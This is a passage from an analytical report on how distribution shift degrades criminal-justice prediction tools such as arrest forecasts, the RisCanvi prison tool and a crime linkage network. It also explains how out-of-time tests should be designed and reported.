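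The base rate in the example rose from 40% to 56% only because of the new mix. An analyst who saw only that number might apply the odds correction, which would multiply everyone's odds by 1.9 and turn 0.6 into 0.74 and 0.2 into 0.32. Those probabilities are wrong, since they average 70% when the rate is 56%. In a similar example from Tasche, the base rate goes from 1% to 5% but the corrected probabilities average 6%, because the new cases' features could not have come from a pure base-rate shift. Agencies can easily check for this error, because after a correct adjustment for base-rate shift, the average forecast for the new cases equals the new base rate.

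A new base rate alone does not determine how to adjust the individual probabilities. Tasche tried eight methods on that example, and seven brought the average probability to about 5%. But they spread the risk across the cases very differently, and the AUC implied by the adjusted probabilities ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

Yao and colleagues, who studied student records, also simulated 50 periods of 5,000 cases with 19 features. They trained a logistic regression on more and more past periods and always tested it on the latest one. When only the averages of the features drifted (a case-mix shift), the AUC stayed flat. When the coefficients drifted, the AUC was stable at first, then declined steadily as older data were added.

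This fits with the fall from 0.71 to 0.57 in the police example, because the test cases changed there, whereas Yao and colleagues kept the test cases the same and varied the training cases. A logistic regression of the right form learns nearly the same coefficients from either mix of training cases, so its ranking of the test cases hardly changes. An agency that compares a tool's AUC in 2020 with its AUC in 2025 is using different test cases, as in the police example. Yao and colleagues also generated the two kinds of drift independently, which they count as a limitation because real shifts may interact.

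### Concept shift

A second hypothetical classifier is a logistic regression with two features, a previous conviction and being under 21. It gives a suspect with neither feature odds of 0.25. A conviction doubles the odds, and being under 21 multiplies them by four. The four types of suspect are equally common. Some years later, the true multiplier for being under 21 has fallen from four to one, so youth no longer matters, much as happened with violent felony arrests in California.

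| Suspect | Classifier's probability | Actual risk later | Probability after intercept correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 or over, no conviction | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 21 or over, conviction | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| Under 21, no conviction | 50% | 20% | 31% |
| Under 21, conviction | 67% | 33% | 47% |

The shift lowers the AUC from 0.70 to 0.54, mainly because the classifier ranks young people without a conviction above older people with one, and that order is now wrong. The probabilities are also too high on average. The average forecast is 43%, but the actual rate is 27%.

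An intercept correction that multiplies everyone's odds by 0.45 lowers the average forecast to 27%. But the older suspects' probabilities, which were exactly right before, are now about half what they should be, and the young suspects' are still too high. The correction shifts every case by the same amount in log-odds, so the order doesn't change and the AUC stays at 0.54. Someone has to re-estimate the age coefficient using outcomes from the later period. A classifier that ranked by conviction alone would then reach an AUC of 0.59, the best these two features now allow.

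Some concept shifts leave the ranking unchanged. If detectives became less likely to catch any suspect, regardless of criminal record, every suspect's risk of arrest would fall, but the order could stay the same. Statisticians call a change covariate shift with posterior drift when the new risk is always an increasing function of the old one. Recalibration can fully correct for it. Tasche suspects that this assumption holds less often than one would hope.

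Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, describe a real change that affected some patients more than others. They predicted whether patients would have an inpatient consultation in the next three months. The overall rate fell from 0.52% to 0.35% in 2019. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, stopped paying for these consultations at about that time, so the rate fell most among patients with conditions common in old age. Among patients with congestive heart failure, it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. Correcting the odds for the overall fall would lower a forecast of 7.5% only to 5.2%, almost three times the true rate.

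*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites research by Liu and colleagues that found concept shift to be the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of data. For criminal records, this explanation is reasonable but only a first guess, because the mix of shifts depends on the institution.

### Fields that officers stop filling in

A classifier can also go wrong when officers fill in the form differently. In the example of 1,000 suspects, half have a conviction. Their conduct and risks have not changed, but a new computer system makes old convictions tedious to look up, so officers now enter only half of them. The database stores an empty field as "no".

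The 250 suspects with a recorded conviction still have a 60% risk. The other 750 all score 0.2, but their true risk is 33%. They include 500 people without a conviction, 100 of whom have a new arrest, and 250 with an unrecorded conviction, 150 of whom have a new arrest. The AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60, and the average forecast drops to 30% while the base rate stays at 40%. If officers stopped looking up convictions altogether, everyone would score 0.2 and the AUC would be 0.5.

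Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, prove that a change in how often data are missing is neither a case-mix shift nor a base-rate shift. They came across the problem in hospital records, where 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a note of vaccination, although at least 75.7% of adults in the region had received a dose. Most had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Adding a question about vaccination to the intake form would have raised the recorded share without changing anyone's health.

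A shift can severely damage a classifier's predictions. For example, a suspect's number of past arrests might have a field in the force's own system and another in a national one. If officers fill in only the national field in the training years, the classifier puts all its weight on that field. If they later switch to the other field, the classifier scores everyone as having no arrests. Zhou and colleagues show that in a case like this the old model does no better than guessing the average for everyone, and that with other combinations of features it can do far worse.

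Keeping "not recorded" apart from "no" in the database takes little effort if the agency starts early. If it does this and officers skip the convictions field at random, half of the suspects might have a blank and a 40% risk, a quarter a "yes" and a 60% risk, and a quarter a "no" and a 20% risk. If officers later skip the field more often, still at random, there will be more blanks, but each of the three answers will carry the same risk as before. This is a case-mix shift, and a classifier trained on the three answers stays calibrated. It may not stay calibrated if officers skip the field for a reason connected with the answer, for example because they look up convictions only for people who seem dangerous.

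### Why test scores rarely identify the cause

The one-feature classifier gives these results under different changes, always with its original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2:

| What changed | AUC | Average forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 40% | 40% |
| Twice as many people without a new arrest | 0.71 | 38% | 25% |
| 90% of suspects have a conviction | 0.57 | 56% | 56% |
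| Risk with a conviction falls from 60% to 35% | 0.59 | 40% | 28% |
| Officers record half of the convictions | 0.60 | 30% | 40% |
| The two groups swap risks | 0.29 | 40% | 40% |

Three different causes bring the AUC to about 0.6, and a test on a few hundred people could not distinguish 0.57 from 0.60. In one of the three cases, the classifier is still correct. Averages can hide a failure, as the swapped risks show. The share of suspects with a conviction and the base rate are unchanged, and the average forecast is perfect, yet the classifier ranks people worse than chance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) singles out this kind of change as especially hard to notice.

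An unchanged AUC can be misleading too. In another simulation by Nieboer and colleagues, the coefficient fell from 3 to 2, which is a concept shift, while the spread of the feature grew by half. The two changes cancelled out and the AUC stayed at 0.92. A significance test proposed for detecting a change of population flagged only 1% to 3% of these samples, but it flagged 18% to 39% of the samples in which the case mix had narrowed and the model was still right.

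Nieboer and colleagues recommend comparing the observed AUC with a benchmark, the AUC the model would have on the new cases if its probabilities were correct. The analyst needs only the new cases' features to compute it. The analyst uses the model to predict a probability for each case, draws an artificial outcome with that probability, and repeats this many times. In the simulation with the weaker coefficient, the benchmark was 0.96, well above the observed 0.92. In the simulation with the narrower case mix, it was 0.88 to 0.89, about the same as the observed 0.88.

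They also tried this on a model that predicts death after a brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 in the trial used to build it and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one study the AUC was 0.68 against a benchmark of 0.69, so a more uniform group of patients explained the drop. In another it was 0.69 against 0.77, which suggests the coefficients were wrong. In the study where the AUC rose to 0.85, the benchmark was 0.73, so the relation between features and death had changed there too, in a way that made ranking easier.

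Ji and colleagues found that comparing a model's AUC from one year to the next can be a poor way to detect a shift. They examined 1,010 prediction tasks in insurance data and counted 98 as shifted because a model trained on the current year clearly beat the previous year's model on the current year's patients. Checking whether the old model's AUC had dropped since the year before flagged 72 tasks, only 37 of which were among the 98. One of the 61 it missed was predicting colonoscopies in 2020, when the old model's AUC rose even though a newly trained model did far better. Shifts were much more common in parts of the population than in the whole, with at least one group of patients affected in 93% of the tasks.

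With labelled cases from both periods, an analyst can split a rise in error into the part due to the case mix and the part due to changed risks. Suppose a police force predicts that every suspect with a conviction will be arrested again and that no other suspect will be. The prediction is wrong for 40% of suspects with a conviction and 20% of the others, or 30% overall when the groups are equal in size. Later, 90% of suspects have a conviction and their risk of arrest has fallen from 60% to 50%, so the error rate is 47%. With the new mix and the old risks, it would have been 38%. The case mix therefore accounts for 8 points of the increase and the changed risk for 9. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the general formula for this split and looks for the subgroups that account for the increase.

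The split compares the risk of the same type of case in two periods, so the type has to occur in both. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) therefore compare risks only among the types of case common to both data sets, and count the error on unfamiliar cases separately. They developed the method for problems such as a model that predicted employment correctly for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, but for 61% in Maryland.

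Real changes seldom come one at a time. Better recording of domestic assaults, for example, can bring all three kinds of shift at once. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, conclude that they cannot assume a pure case-mix shift, base-rate shift or missing-data shift in any of the medical data they analysed. Even when a drop in AUC has a single cause, that cause is hard to identify from the drop alone. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, a tool that predicts which antibiotics will work against an infection, found that the AUC was about 0.04 lower when they split their data by date than at random. Changes in the bacteria, the patients or the laboratories' reporting could each produce a gap of that size.

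Van Amsterdam suggests that the direction of cause and effect can indicate whether a shift will change AUC or calibration. If the features cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease, the mix of features usually varies, so calibration should hold and AUC should change. If the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, the base rate usually varies, so AUC should hold and calibration should change. The evidence is 1,170 tests of 342 models in heart medicine. Changes in AUC varied about eight times as much for models that forecast the future as for models that diagnose a present condition, although only 16 of the tests concerned diagnosis.

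By this reasoning, crime linkage resembles diagnosis, because a shared offender makes two crimes look alike. A linkage model's ranking should therefore withstand a large rise in one-off offences better than its probabilities do. Arrest forecasts resemble the other type only superficially, because a past arrest does not cause the next one in the way that smoking causes heart disease. Both arrests result from a person's conduct and how closely the police watch that person. Van Amsterdam treats such cases as a third type, in which a shift in a hidden common cause can damage both ranking and calibration.

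Even complete outcome data sometimes cannot show whether the suspects changed or only the way officers record them. In the force with the tedious computer system, the table lists 250 suspects with a conviction, who have a 60% risk, and 750 without one, who have a 33% risk. The table would be identical if convictions had really become rarer and people without one had become more dangerous. Every AUC, benchmark and calibration test would give the same result in both cases, so the agency would have to ask its officers how they fill in the form.

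## How should a test on later years be built?

In practice, a classifier handles only cases that arise after its training data ends. A random split trains it on some cases that are more recent than some test cases.

Suppose a police force has an archive for 2010 to 2015, with equal numbers of suspects each year. In the first three years, officers rearrest 60% of suspects who have a drug conviction. The force then cuts back on drug policing, and the share falls to 40%. If the developers split the archive at random, the classifier learns a risk of 50% for these suspects, and the rate in the test set is also 50%, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. In 2016 the rate is still 40%, so the forecasts are ten points too high. Training on 2010 to 2014 and testing on 2015 would have revealed the problem, because the forecast would have been 52% and the actual rate 40%.

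In *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022) looked for this gap in records of cancer, intensive care, liver transplants and COVID-19. For each past date, they trained the models a hospital could have trained at the time and tested them on later periods. The AUC from a random split was mostly higher than the AUC of any of these models.

A random split can also favour a model that does worse on later data. On the colon cancer data, boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) had an AUC of 0.871 on a random split, and logistic regression had 0.867. The boosted trees kept their lead for about four years after training, then fell behind. On national COVID-19 data they fell behind after about seven months. Prisons and police forces may keep a tool for a decade, which is longer than the lead lasted in either case.

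### One cut-off date or several

The simplest out-of-time test uses one cut-off date. Developers usually choose settings such as the number of trees on a validation period between the training and test cases, so that the test years don't influence the model's design. *ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) split a collection of British legislation sorted by subject into laws from 1975 to 2002 for training, 2002 to 2008 for validation and 2009 to 2018 for testing.

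They argue that a single cut-off can mislead when an unusual event, such as Brexit or the pandemic, affects one side of it more than the other. A force that trains on cases up to 2019 and tests on 2020 will measure how well its model predicts during a lockdown, which may be a poor guide to 2023. If the lockdown falls in the training data instead, the model may do badly in an ordinary year. The insurance study by Ji and colleagues shows how much the choice of year can matter. They found a shift in 98 prediction tasks, of which 62 were in 2020 and 36 were in all the earlier years combined.

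Testing at several cut-offs reduces this risk. Santosh and colleagues train on everything up to one period, test on the next, then move the cut-off forward and repeat. A single bad result out of eight suggests an unusual year, whereas a steady decline suggests something more lasting. But the eight results provide less evidence than eight independent tests would, because the training sets overlap and an unusual year stays in every later training set.

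Developers also have to decide how far back each training set should go. A growing window keeps all the history, and a sliding window keeps only the most recent periods. Zhou and colleagues kept four. Short windows can make models less accurate on later data, as happened with their lung cancer data. From 1988 to 2003 the registries used a particular scheme to code how far a tumour had spread, and models came to rely on it. When it disappeared, models trained only on those years lost much of their accuracy, while models also trained on earlier years lost less. But on the national COVID-19 data, the sliding window did better however old the model was.

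A growing window also contains more cases, which helps a model for reasons unrelated to time. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues drew a random sample of the full history that was the same size as the sliding window. On their smallest data set, about 35,000 patients, models trained on the sample or the window both did worse than models trained on the full history, so the number of cases mattered more there than how recent they were.

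The cut-offs should be spaced as far apart as the agency's planned model updates. DSSG's *Experiment Algorithm Deep Dive* documents Triage, a toolkit for building and testing predictive models. Triage starts from the latest workable cut-off and steps backwards by the agency's update interval, which is six months in DSSG's sample settings. An agency that updates its model every five years needs tests on cases up to five years after training, because a series of six-month tests would overstate its model's performance.

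### A matrix of training and test periods

Developers who have trained a model at each cut-off can score every model on every period and put the results in a grid. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) call this grid a temporal drift matrix in *Drift Happens*. The figures below are invented AUCs for a model that predicts new arrests.

| Trained on cases up to | Tested on 2018 | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2021 |
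|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 2019 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 2021 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Each row follows one model across test years, and each column compares different models on the same test cases. The columns show that the model trained up to 2018 did poorly in 2020 and 2021 for different reasons. In 2020, even a model trained on that year's cases reached only 0.65, so the cases were hard to rank. In 2021, a model with up-to-date training reached 0.71 and the 2018 model only 0.64, so the 2018 model was out of date by then.

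The cells on the diagonal and to its left need care because their test periods are also training periods. Holzinger and Colletti set aside 30% of the cases in every period before any training, and use only those cases to test models on periods the models were trained on. For later periods they use all the cases. They applied the method to school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts. The models that were most accurate within the training period tended to lose accuracy fastest, as the boosted trees did on the cancer data.

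### Is the later year harder, or is the model stale?

A study can separate these two explanations without a full matrix, but it needs a reference model, trained on the later period and scored on it too. Ji and colleagues used such models to find the shifts in their insurance data. With the reference model's score, the drop in the old model's score splits into two parts:

AUC(old model, old cases) − AUC(old model, new cases) = [AUC(old model, old cases) − AUC(new model, new cases)] + [AUC(new model, new cases) − AUC(old model, new cases)]

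Training a new model on the later period makes it possible to split the old model's drop in score into two parts. The difference between the two models' scores, each on its own period, measures how much harder the later period is. The difference between their scores on the later cases measures how outdated the old model is. These differences always add up to the total drop because the new model's score cancels out, but calculating either one requires that score.

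In the earlier example of a classifier that used previous convictions and youth, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.54 when youth stopped mattering. The best possible ranking of the later cases using those two features had an AUC of 0.59. So 0.11 of the drop came from the later cases being harder to rank, and retraining could recover only the other 0.05, which came from the classifier being out of date.

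Ji and colleagues give a real case in which staleness was close to zero. They predicted which patients would have a blood test showing slow clotting. The 2017 model did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a model trained on 2018 data did about as well in 2018 as the 2017 model did. The drop may therefore have been random fluctuation rather than ageing.

If the later cases are easier to classify, the test can also hide that a model has gone stale. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, Levin, Baker and colleagues tried to detect school pupils who exploit maths tutoring software, for instance by asking for hints until the answer appears. They trained four kinds of model on each of two datasets, from 2005 and 2021. The last two columns in the table are the two bracketed terms in the equation.

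| Model | Old model, old data | New model, new data | Old model, new data | Harder data | Stale model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.716 | −0.002 | 0.022 |
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.929 | 0.509 | −0.145 | 0.420 |
| Neural network | 0.649 | 0.879 | 0.398 | −0.230 | 0.481 |
| Boosted trees | 0.763 | 0.921 | 0.333 | −0.158 | 0.588 |

The random forest's AUC fell by 0.275 between the old data and the new, but a random forest trained on the new data scored 0.420 higher than the old one. The old boosted trees ranked the 2021 pupils worse than chance. The software had changed a good deal, including its feedback on errors, and Levin and colleagues could not tell which change caused the decline. The new data contained only 31 examples of the behaviour, so the new models' scores are uncertain, but for every model except the decision tree the gap is too wide to be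 due to chance.

Developers must score the reference model on later cases that it was not trained on. Levin and colleagues did this by rotating the test set among groups of pupils. The reference model also needs about as many training cases as the old model had. If it is trained on one year of data and the old model was trained on ten, it may do badly because it had too few cases, which would make the old model look less outdated than it is.

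### What criminal records add

Most of these designs come from medicine, education or general machine learning. One complication with criminal records is that the same person can account for many cases. In Durham, someone arrested in 2012 and again in 2013 could appear both in the training data for HART, the custody tool, and in Urwin's test on 2013. The label for the 2012 arrest covers the next two years, so the offence behind the 2013 arrest may already be in the training data as an outcome. A flexible model can also identify a person by an unusual combination of age, postcode and first offence, and in effect look up the outcome.

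It is better to report the result for all test cases, and then separately for people who are new to the model, than to remove everyone who appears in both the training and test data. In real use, a tool will be applied to some people whose earlier cases it was trained on. Splitting by date is even harder for crime linkage, because known series in the National Crime Agency's data last nearly eight years on average, so any cut-off date divides many of them. This is an argument for random folds.

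The test also has to use each case as it stood when the official made the decision. Suppose a man leaves custody in March, and in June a court convicts him of a burglary committed in January. A researcher who pulls his record from today's database will find the conviction, and the model's test score will then reflect information the custody officer could not have had.

Triage deals with this by giving every case an as-of date. In DSSG's example of building inspections, the as-of date is the day officials plan the inspections, not the day an inspector visits. Triage selects past events by the date they became known and builds the label from a fixed span after the as-of date. When it fills a gap in a feature with an average, it takes the average from cases with the same as-of date. This requires a database that keeps the date of each entry, which a police system that overwrites old values can't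 provide.

The test must leave time to observe outcomes for both the training cases and the test cases. If the label covers the five years after release, a model that goes into use on 1 January 2019 can be trained only on people released by the end of 2013. If the test covers all releases in 2019, the last outcomes will not be known until the end of 2024.

A test that ignores the delay before deployment makes the model's training data look more recent than it could have been in use. Urwin tested HART on cases from 2013, but the outcomes for its last training year were not complete until the end of 2014, so nobody could have used that model in 2013. The test therefore did not cover the three and a half years between the end of HART's training data and its launch. Similarly, in a drift matrix, the cells just to the right of the diagonal may describe models that no agency could have built in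 time to use on those cases.

When an outcome is rare, test periods can't be very short, because the precision of an AUC depends mostly on the number of cases in the rarer class. By a standard approximation, with plenty of negatives and an AUC of 0.70, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80 with 31 positives, from 0.64 to 0.76 with 100, and from 0.67 to 0.73 with 500. With 100 positives in each cell, a developer could not rely on most of the differences in the invented matrix. Longer test periods give more cases but make it harder to tell when a change happened. Zhou and colleagues chose a window of four periods to have enough positive cases.

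### Outcomes that arrive on one side first

A person who reoffends can be labelled as a reoffender within weeks of release, but a person who doesn't can be labelled as a non-reoffender only after the whole follow-up period has passed. Cases still within that period therefore include some confirmed reoffenders but no confirmed non-reoffenders.

This problem affected one of the best-known data sets in the field. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year data, which included anyone with two years of follow-up and anyone who had reoffended sooner. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up.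 ProPublica correctly dropped the people assessed after that date who had not reoffended, but kept the 998 who had. The two-year reoffending rate in its data was therefore 45.1%, whereas applying the same cut-off to everyone gives 36.2%.

The mistake did not affect some statistics, such as the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. But the rate was unaffected only because the COMPAS scores already existed. When someone trains a new model on such data, the extra reoffenders influence the model and can change its false positive rate.

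### The Catalan prison study

Singh and Castillo faced the same problem with RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, and deliberately kept the recent reoffenders. Their training data include all 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014, 44% of which led to reoffending. From 2015 to 2018, they include only the 1,958 releases of people already known to have reoffended. The test set is all 1,881 releases from 2019, 29% of which led to reoffending.

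The full data set has 17,542 releases, which leaves 7,484 for 2015 to 2018. The published rates imply that about 2,700 of those led to reoffending. The training set therefore has nearly three quarters of the reoffenders from those years and none of the roughly 4,800 non-reoffenders. Reoffenders make up 55% of the whole training set, almost twice their share in the test year.

One of the models was boosted trees, which an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi. Its false positive rate rose from 26% on the training data to 47% on the 2019 releases, while the share of reoffenders it missed fell from 18% to 12%. At those rates, it flagged about 59% of the people released in 2019.

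The lower reoffending rate in 2019 can't explain this by itself, because a change in the base rate alone doesn't change the false positive rate. Overfitting probably explains only a little. The 26% was measured on the cases the model learned from, which makes the model look better than it is. But Singh and Castillo also built a simple scoring system with whole-number weights, which is much less able to memorise cases, and its false positive rate rose almost as much, from 26% to 43%.

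The split could have raised the false positive rate. Unless the training reweighted the cases, the extra reoffenders multiply everyone's predicted odds of reoffending by about 1.5, so a person with a true risk of 40% gets a forecast of about 51%. This happens in both the training data and the test, so it affects the level of the false positive rate more than the gap between the two.

The other effect appears mainly in the later test. Every training case from 2015 to 2018 is a reoffender, so any feature that became more common after 2014 will look like a sign of reoffending. Suppose prison staff marked 20% of people as impulsive before 2015 and 40% afterwards, and the mark was unrelated to risk. In this training set, 62% of the people with the mark would be reoffenders, compared with 53% of the others. A model would learn to give people with the mark a higher risk score, and in 2019 it would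 do so for twice the share of people as before 2015.

The study also contains a rough control, the RisCanvi model now in use, which was not trained on this split. Its false positive rate rose as well, from 2.9% for the 2010–2014 releases to 5.2% for those of 2019, while it missed about 84% of reoffenders in both periods. So the non-reoffenders of 2019 received higher risk scores than earlier ones even from a model that the split could not have affected. If the scores follow a bell curve, non-reoffenders' scores rose by 0.27 standard deviations under RisCanvi and by 0.55 under the boosted trees. By this crude comparison, perhaps half of the boosted trees' rise reflects a real change in the prisoners or in how staff assess them. The true share could be well above or below half, because the two models weigh the features differently and flag very different numbers of people.

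Training the same model only on the years with complete follow-up would answer this directly. Singh and Castillo tried that, and also tried using the incomplete years probabilistically. They report that both gave consistently lower accuracy but omit the figures. That is some evidence for their split, but accuracy is a weak guide here, because predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 71% of the 2019 releases, while the boosted trees were right for 64%. The false positive rates from those trials would be more useful. If Singh and Castillo compared the set-ups on the 2019 releases, the test year also influenced the choice of training data.

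Singh and Castillo describe 2010 to 2014 as fully observed, but the follow-up for 2014 does not end before the test year. Someone who left prison on 30 June 2014 could still count as a reoffender until 30 June 2019. The training data for a model ready for use at the start of 2019 could have included confirmed non-reoffenders only from releases up to the end of 2013. This probably matters less than the one-sided years, since the training data are only one year too recent.

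The test also relies on a single cut-off, and the follow-up for the 2019 releases ran through the pandemic, when lockdowns and court delays may have lowered the recorded reoffending rate. Because the data count releases, not people, someone released in 2013 who went back to prison could also be among the 2019 releases.

Singh and Castillo defend their split by arguing that any training set put together at the time of deployment lacks confirmed non-reoffenders among recent releases, so the gap reflects the reality of predicting reoffending. They are right that those labels are missing, but an agency need not include recent reoffenders without recent non-reoffenders. It could leave out the recent years, or predict reoffending within one year instead of five. It could also use survival analysis, a family of methods that can include a person who has been out for three years without reoffending,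 without treating them as a confirmed non-reoffender.

Singh and Castillo give the missing non-reoffenders as one reason a more lenient policy worked well. They scored each prisoner with 78 similarly accurate models and kept the lowest score. This cut the false positive rate in 2019 to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed to 31%.

### What a report of an out-of-time test should state

- The dates of the first and last training cases, the first and last test cases, and the last outcome in the training data, along with the age the model will reach in use.
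- The definition of the outcome, the length of the follow-up, and whether every case on both sides had all of it.
- Any rule for leaving out cases, and whether it treats cases with and without the outcome alike.
- Whether any person or crime series appears on both sides, with a separate result for people new to the model.
- How the developers made sure that each feature was available on the day of the decision.
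- The number of cases with the outcome in each set, the base rates, and confidence intervals for the main results.
- Discrimination and calibration at every cut-off, including the bad years.
- The score of a reference model trained on the later period and tested on the same cases.
- Every set-up that the developers tried, and whether the test years influenced their choice.

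## What happened when a crime linkage model met cases from after 2021?

Zhan and colleagues trained their linkage model on offences recorded between January 1990 and November 2021 and tested it on solved offences from 2021 to 2025. Their preferred version had an AUC of 0.84 in cross-validation on the older offences but only 0.66 on the later ones. The version that performed worst in cross-validation performed best on the later offences.

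The model is meant to help analysts in the National Crime Agency's Serious Crime Analysis Section, who look for series among serious sexual offences. An analyst starts from one offence, called the index offence in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), and searches a database of about 37,000 cases for others by the same person.

### How the model works

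The researchers first tried their method on 1,482 offences in 493 series, each offence with one offender, one victim and one scene. Their network had an AUC of 0.85, and plain logistic regression had 0.86. In the main data, an incident can involve several offenders, victims and places, and the database doesn't show which offender did what. If any part of an incident included an attribute, the researchers entered a 1 for the whole incident.

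The model is a Siamese network, which means that it has two identical halves with the same weights. Each half reads one offence and compresses its 446 yes/no features first to 128 numbers and then to a code of eight. Training tries to give offences by the same person similar codes. For a pair whose codes lie a distance d apart, the main training penalty is

y·d² + (1 − y)·max(5 − d, 0)²

where y is 1 if the same offender committed both offences and 0 if not. A linked pair costs more the further apart its codes lie. An unlinked pair costs something only if its codes are less than 5 apart, so the network has no reason to push them any further. A second component, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original 446 values from the code, which discourages the network from discarding too much.

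The model takes in the distance between the two scenes and the time between the offences only at the decoder, because these two numbers would have little influence alongside 446 others at the input. Moving them there raised the AUC from 0.764 to 0.773, a gain smaller than the usual variation between folds. According to the published formulas, the finished model scores a pair from the two codes alone, so distance and time affect the score only through what the network learned in training. Analysts rely on geography much more directly. When Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues tracked the eyes of six analysts as they used a related tool, the analysts looked most at geographical proximity.

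The researchers also merged features, so that "shopping mall car park" and "sports complex car park" became "car park". They tried five merging schemes, which they call maps. Analysts at the agency designed Map 1, and forensic psychologists designed Map 2. Map 3 combines the two, using the broader category wherever they differ. Map 4, which the psychologists based on the research literature, merges the most, and Map 5 is a version of Map 4 that merges less. Officers agree more easily on broad categories, which might help a model stay accurate on later cases.

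### Folds that keep each series together

Zhan and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They put all offences from one series in the same fold, so the model was never tested on a series it had trained on. They also built test pairs only from offences within the same fold. Each fold holds about 2,400 offences, or about 2.9 million pairs.

The researchers rejected a split by date because crime series last nearly eight years on average, so a cut-off would break up many of them. They also say that random assignment gives each fold a balanced mix of periods, but this means their cross-validation can't show whether the model becomes less accurate on later cases.

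About two thirds of the series by convicted offenders in the unit's records last less than six months, but a few very long ones pull up the average and make the problem look worse than it is. A time split can also keep series whole. The researchers could have trained on offences up to 2011, tested on pairs whose later offence came after that, and removed anyone in the test set from the training set. They could have repeated this at several cut-offs. This would have left them with less training data, but would probably have given them more linked pairs to test on than the later batch did.

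### The results on later offences

The later batch has 1,165 solved offences, of which 1,049 are apparent one-offs and 116 belong to series. All the offences together make 678,030 possible pairs, of which 68 are linked.

| Features used | Number of features | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on 2021–2025 offences | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 446 | 0.77 | 0.611 | 0.16 |
| Map 1 | 282 | 0.83 | 0.620 | 0.21 |
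| Map 2 | 384 | 0.77 | 0.692 | 0.08 |
| Map 3 | 266 | 0.80 | 0.702 | 0.10 |
| Map 4 | 217 | 0.76 | 0.716 | 0.04 |
| Map 5 | 286 | 0.84 | 0.657 | 0.18 |

Map 5, the best scheme in cross-validation, came fourth on the later offences, and Map 4 went from last to first. An agency that had chosen a scheme by cross-validation would have picked Map 5, whose AUC on the later offences was about six points lower than Map 4's.

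With only 68 linked pairs, though, the later figures are uncertain. When unlinked pairs are plentiful, a standard approximation for the variance of an AUC of A is

(2A²/(1 + A) − A²) / 68

For Map 4, this gives a standard error of 0.035 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.79. The interval for Map 1 is 0.55 to 0.69. The approximation treats the linked pairs as independent, but one offender can account for several pairs, so the true intervals are a little wider. If each of the 116 offences has its partners in the batch, the 68 pairs must come from 50 series of two offences, four of three and one of four, so the test depends on about 55 offenders.

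The falls in AUC of 0.16 to 0.21 for Map 1, Map 5 and the full set of features are far too large to be chance, but Map 4's fall of 0.04 could be. The later AUCs of Maps 2, 3 and 4 are too close together to rank. Map 4's lead of 0.10 over Map 1 is probably real, because both were tested on the same 68 pairs, which removes some of the noise from the comparison. Six schemes are too few to show that a high cross-validation score is a bad sign, but the results give no support for choosing a scheme by that score. They also don't show that broader categories stay accurate for longer. Map 4 has the fewest features and did best, but Map 2 has the most of any map and did better than Maps 1 and 5.

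Cross-validation probably also overstated the model's performance slightly. The researchers compared several designs on the older data and kept the best one. The AUC was 0.52 with one layer in each part of the network, 0.77 with two, 0.71 with three and 0.64 with four. The best of many versions usually scores well partly by luck on the cases used to choose it. This can't explain a fall of 0.18, but it makes the starting score less reliable.

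The published results for later years cover only the new network. In cross-validation on the main data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, and an older Siamese network reached 0.83 with Map 5. Either might have lost more or less performance than the new network on cases from after 2021. In other fields, flexible models have lost accuracy faster than simple ones, so testing the logistic regression on the later cases would have been a useful comparison.

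### How much work the model saves

Zhan and colleagues also report how many pairs each version flags as possible links, but not the cut-off score they used. The share of pairs flagged varies widely.

| Features used | Share of all pairs flagged | Linked pairs found, of 68 | Flagged pairs for each link found | Linked pairs found at a 15% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | 35 | 5,000 | 21 |
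| Map 1 | 59% | 53 | 7,500 | 18 |
| Map 2 | 26% | 40 | 4,500 | 29 |
| Map 3 | 24% | 39 | 4,200 | 29 |
| Map 4 | 34% | 48 | 4,800 | 26 |
| Map 5 | 14% | 29 | 3,300 | 29 |

The researchers describe Map 1 as the best choice for finding as many links as possible, because it found 53 of the 68, a recall of 78%. But it flagged 59% of all pairs, and flagging that many at random would have found 40 links. An agency willing to review that many pairs could expect to find about 56 links by taking every pair that Map 4 flags and adding random pairs until it reached 59%.

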